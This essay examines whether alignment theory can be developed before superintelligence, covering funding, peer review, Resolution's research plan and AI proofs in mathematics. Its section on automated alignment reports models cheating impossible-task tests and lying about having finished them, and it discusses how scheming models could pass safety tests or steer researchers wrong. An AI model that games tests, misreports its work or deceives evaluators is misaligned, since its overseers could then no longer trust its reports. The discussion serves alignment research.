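Manifund uses the Resolution grant to argue that its regrantors chose well in 2023. It treats donations as if they were shares in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's value, so the return is

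$$\frac{0.2\times \$160\text{ million}}{\$599{,}700}\approx 53$$

This is a good measure of how well the regrantors anticipated other funders, but it would be the same even if singular learning theory turned out to be useless for alignment. The later funders also did not judge independently, since Hoogland himself thinks the first public grant helped persuade them.

### Staffing, votes and peer review

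Arb Research's shallow reviews try to count the people working on each program. The entry on *Natural abstractions* estimates between 1 and 10 full-time staff, a range too wide to show whether the program is growing. The entry's list of outputs is an even weaker guide, because only one of them is by Wentworth and Lorell, and another, Huh and colleagues' paper on the Platonic representation hypothesis, came from outside the program. Groups' own figures are more exact. CORAL had two researchers when it asked for a third, and Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff in 2024. Staffing mostly shows which work people can get paid to do, so it largely reflects funders' decisions.

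LessWrong's annual review asks the forum's users to nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old, which gives early excitement time to fade. But the voters already like this kind of writing, and a clear, original post can do well even if its thesis is wrong. Written reviews are more informative than votes. Kosoy's review of developmental interpretability, for example, named specific gaps that other researchers can check.

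Some people and organizations also have several roles. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lightcone Commons, and it received SFF grants on behalf of Wentworth and Lorell. Kosoy and Wentworth, who endorsed Timaeus, depend on some of the same funders. None of this is improper in a small field, but five endorsements from such a group are much weaker evidence than five from people without these ties.

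Machine-learning conferences bring in more outsiders. ICML, one of the largest, accepted *Patterning* in 2026, and Richens and Everitt presented their theorem about causal world models at ICLR in 2024. Referees can check a proof, ask for a missing comparison or notice that someone has already done the work. But they have no particular reason to ask whether a result would help to align a more capable system, so they may accept a paper that is correct and new but irrelevant to alignment. Conceptual work may not suit these conferences at all.

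The Alignment Journal is meant to fill that gap. Its founders want to favour scientific and conceptual understanding over higher benchmark scores. They think academic venues are slow and opaque, and that forums lack depth and a recognized way to certify good work. *An Alignment Journal* proposes crediting reviewers, paying for reviews and publishing reviewer-written abstracts, the last two much like ILIAD's plans for its proceedings. One reader of the proposal thought "theoretical AI safety" would describe the journal's scope better than "alignment". The journal has begun inviting authors to submit.

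The Alignment Journal's list of people includes Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist. Resolution will probably produce a large share of the papers in this area, so to stay independent the journal will need reviewers who don't work there and don't hope to.

Of these judgments, a signed review by an expert who has examined a particular claim is the best evidence, because others can check the reasons and know who gave them. But reviewers can mostly assess only what a paper contains. Someone outside the program has to use a method to find out whether it works. Ji and colleagues did this for the local learning coefficient and found that the standard sampler wrecked the language model it was supposed to measure. By contrast, Hoogland reports that an independent researcher detected backdoors with a method closely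 related to the one Timaeus had proposed.

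## Whether automated research lets theory arrive in time

Theory may arrive too late even if it is well funded and favourably reviewed. Kosoy published her program in 2018 and says it still has a long way to go, and Watanabe has been developing singular learning theory for more than two decades. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years. But he thinks AI can now do much of the theoretical work, and he helped found Resolution partly to test that idea.

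If alignment theory is on course to arrive too late, automation can change that only by speeding up theory more than the rest of AI research. Suppose that at the current pace alignment theory needs another 20 years and superintelligence another five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence arrives in six months and the theory in two years. The theory comes first only if its speed-up is more than four times that of the other research.

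### Resolution's plan

Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later because, it says, a formal-verification startup was already using that name. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, and Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Resolution wants to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its grant from Coefficient Giving also pays for a large amount of computing.

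The founders want good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect that it will behave well. They call this a priori confidence. Irving doubts that such reasons can come from today's models, because people can still check most of what those models do. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, its answers stayed inoffensive, but it would write horribly racist poems. More capable models may generalize better, but Irving doesn't want to rely on that for a much bigger change than the one from factual questions to poetry.

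Resolution says it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to work, so it plans to try many. These include learning theory, agent foundations, the study of "personas" (the correlated traits that make up a model's character) and scalable oversight (supervising an AI on tasks that people can't reliably judge themselves). The founders hope that partial results will fill one another's gaps. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to encourage, and scalable oversight could help determine that. Game theorists might prove that an oversight method is safe once training reaches a stable state, but learning theorists would have to show that training can reach it.

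Automated researchers will also produce much work that only looks like progress. Resolution proposes filtering it through both proofs and experiments. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and each filter passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. After one filter, 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones remain, so only 8% of those left are good. After both, about 8 good and 10 bad ones remain, so 45% are good. This assumes the two filters' errors are unrelated. If half of the bad ideas that pass one filter also pass the other, only 14% of those left are good. This could easily happen if the theorem and the experiment share a mistaken definition.

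The history of debate, a method of scalable oversight, shows how an experiment can find a problem and theory can suggest how widely it applies. In debate, two AIs argue about an answer in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest one will have the advantage. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with people arguing about physics problems that the judge had not seen. Dishonest debaters could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this problem is easy to model mathematically and could affect any method of scalable oversight, and that nobody has a good solution.

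Resolution is open about the weaknesses of its plan. Its theories will describe simplified systems, so even a formal proof will leave something for experiments to test. The founders say that no nonprofit theory group, including Timaeus, has yet affected deep learning at frontier scale. They also aren't confident that automation will work in time.

### What AI has done in mathematics

There is now strong evidence that AI can prove theorems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others,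 which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

They put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was about $1,000 to $11,000, far less than a mathematician's annual salary. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost all the results came from one agent given one prompt.

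On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample has the same topology as an ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

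GPT-6 Astra has also contributed to alignment theory itself by improving Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound. The result is small next to the Riemann hypothesis, but it is the kind of help Resolution is counting on.

A 9% success rate is very high for major open problems, but it would be a poor basis for a plan that needs particular theorems. If a safety argument depended on three unrelated theorems of that difficulty, the chance of proving all three would be less than 0.1%. Irving hopes that the theorems alignment needs will be much easier, because so few people have tried to prove them. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers could make progress on some questions in six months to a year if the necessary mathematics is shallow, but he thinks the prospects are poor if it requires decades of deep theory-building.

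Someone also has to understand the results. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he was sure that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some practical. Alignment theorists have less time to wait, since they need to turn a theorem into a change in training before someone trains a superintelligence.

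### Choosing what to prove

In all these cases, people had already decided what the problem was, and they had often supplied the main concepts too. One of the two disproofs of the smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison and two colleagues had defined for studying four-dimensional spaces (Morrison, 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). The Lean proof covers the other disproof. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two completely different problems (Proofs and Prompts, 2026, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*). Seeing that an old idea fits a new problem is creative work, but alignment theorists often lack a suitable idea to start from.

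A proof checker can't verify that a definition is the right one. An AI could prove that the leaked signal in Wentworth's example has zero correlation with the internal signal, and an eavesdropper would still learn a great deal from the leaked signal. A valid proof about the wrong definition of "honest" or "corrigible" could be worse than no proof, because people would trust it.

Resolution's founders agree that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models are much worse at it than the best human researchers. Irving imagines people trying out definitions while AIs prove conjectures, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments. For example, he would like to see a mathematical model of a network that is trained first on human text and then repeatedly on data it has generated. Researchers could reject any version that failed to reproduce "subliminal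 learning", in which a language model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference.

Faster proofs can therefore also help with definitions. RESI, a research institute whose founders include cryptographers, expects definitions and constructions to develop together, as they did in cryptography. A new protocol may suggest the right concept, and an impossibility result may show that the problem is badly posed. Kosoy's first conjecture about inferring an agent's goals, for example, was false. An AI that could refute such a conjecture in an afternoon could save researchers months, though it would catch only the mistakes that somebody had thought to test for.

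Agent foundations researchers are less hopeful. Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat have joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni on a new team at Resolution. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists projects on concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. None is yet a conjecture that an AI could be told to prove. Gillen thinks using AI is worth trying but doesn't know how much it will help, and expects the team's work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon.

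### Errors that reviewers can't catch

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case against automated alignment. It argues that AI agents could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Two of its four authors, Pfau and Irving, are founders of Resolution, which launched a month after the paper appeared.

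Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as judging what an experiment implies about a future model. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. If developers train agents to win human approval on those tasks, the remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

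Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of test, a scheming model (one that secretly pursues a hidden goal) passes half the time, and the two are equally likely at first. After ten passes on independent tests, the probability of scheming is only 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption that would let a scheming model pass every one, the probability is about 9%, even though no individual result is wrong. AI researchers that have the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

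The developers' own reports also show that agents still make ordinary errors. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and both companies have since released better ones. Agents also showed poor judgement on a benchmark of 82 tasks that are easy for human researchers, such as spotting fabricated data or recognizing a dead end. Clark reports in *Import AI 461* that Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 68.3%.

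Automation helps theory most with proving theorems, since a computer can check a proof. It helps much less with showing that the theorems apply, because a safety argument also needs assumptions about real networks, and deciding whether they hold is often a fuzzy task. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more optimistic about experimental alignment work, because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He thinks other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

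A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* raised the possibility that capabilities research is easier to automate. Companies can measure capabilities by revenue, for instance, but must rely on fallible human judgement for alignment. Irving argues that a company that gets capabilities wrong has a weak model and can try again, but may not have another chance if it gets the alignment of a superintelligence wrong. With a 20% chance of such a failure in each generation, the chance of getting through five generations is 33%.

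Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that the assistants are scheming. Formal mathematics offers some protection, because a checker applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it. A hostile assistant could still propose a subtly wrong definition, hide an important counterexample or steer people towards harmless but useless problems. Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, says the hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, when people would have the least time to check their work.

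### Problems ready for automated researchers

A reviewer of Kosoy's agenda on LessWrong asked who was thinking hard about what armies of automated alignment researchers would actually do. The reviewer suggested that solving her open problems could be one of their main tasks. Her program is well suited to this in one respect, because a regret bound is an exact statement that an AI can prove or refute. The other programs vary:

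| Program | Work AI could start now | What people still need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | Prove tighter regret bounds and find fast algorithms | Which hypotheses suit an agent in the real world |
| Singular learning theory | Calculate exact coefficients for more networks and test the samplers against them | Whether simpler solutions are usually safer or more dangerous |
| Causal incentives | Extend the path tests to several agents and repeat the MONA experiments with longer tasks | Which diagram describes a real training process |
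| Natural abstractions | Look for natural latents in simulated worlds and in networks trained on them | A definition that covers concepts such as "dog" and "three" |
| Agent foundations | Search for counterexamples to proposed definitions | What "agent", "goal" and "trust" should mean |

Singular learning theory is probably the best placed to benefit from automation, since researchers can check many of its claims by both proof and experiment. Infra-Bayesianism has the clearest theorems to prove, but automation would speed up the part of the program that already works. It still lacks a connection to neural networks, which nobody has stated as a conjecture. Funders' questions can be just as open-ended. UK AISI, for example, asks researchers to understand how training dynamics shape generalization, and a proof checker can't determine when they have done so.

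A convincing test would begin with a prediction about a frontier model. Theorists working with automated researchers would prove that one training method fails as models become more capable and that another does not. They would publish what kind of failure they expected and roughly when. An AI company would then train models both ways, and people who hadn't seen the prediction would look for failures. If the theorists predicted the results clearly better than the company's own researchers did, and the company changed its training as a result, theory would have arrived in time to be useful. A proof that no method of a certain kind can work would also count, if the predicted failures appeared.

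Two years is long enough to expect one such result if the mathematics is as shallow as Irving hopes. If automated researchers have proved hundreds of theorems about alignment by the end of 2028 and none has passed a test like this, then something other than a shortage of proofs held theory back. Success would still leave some doubt about superintelligence, because the test would use weaker models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Irving in August 2026, thinks that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current institutions (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), though Irving strongly disagreed.

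Even a successful theory might come too late for companies to use. Irving told 80,000 Hours that safer training methods could be two to ten times slower, which a company in a close race would be reluctant to accept. He thinks the right time to slow down is now, and that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough to do it. Gillen also generally prioritizes delaying superintelligence over technical safety research.
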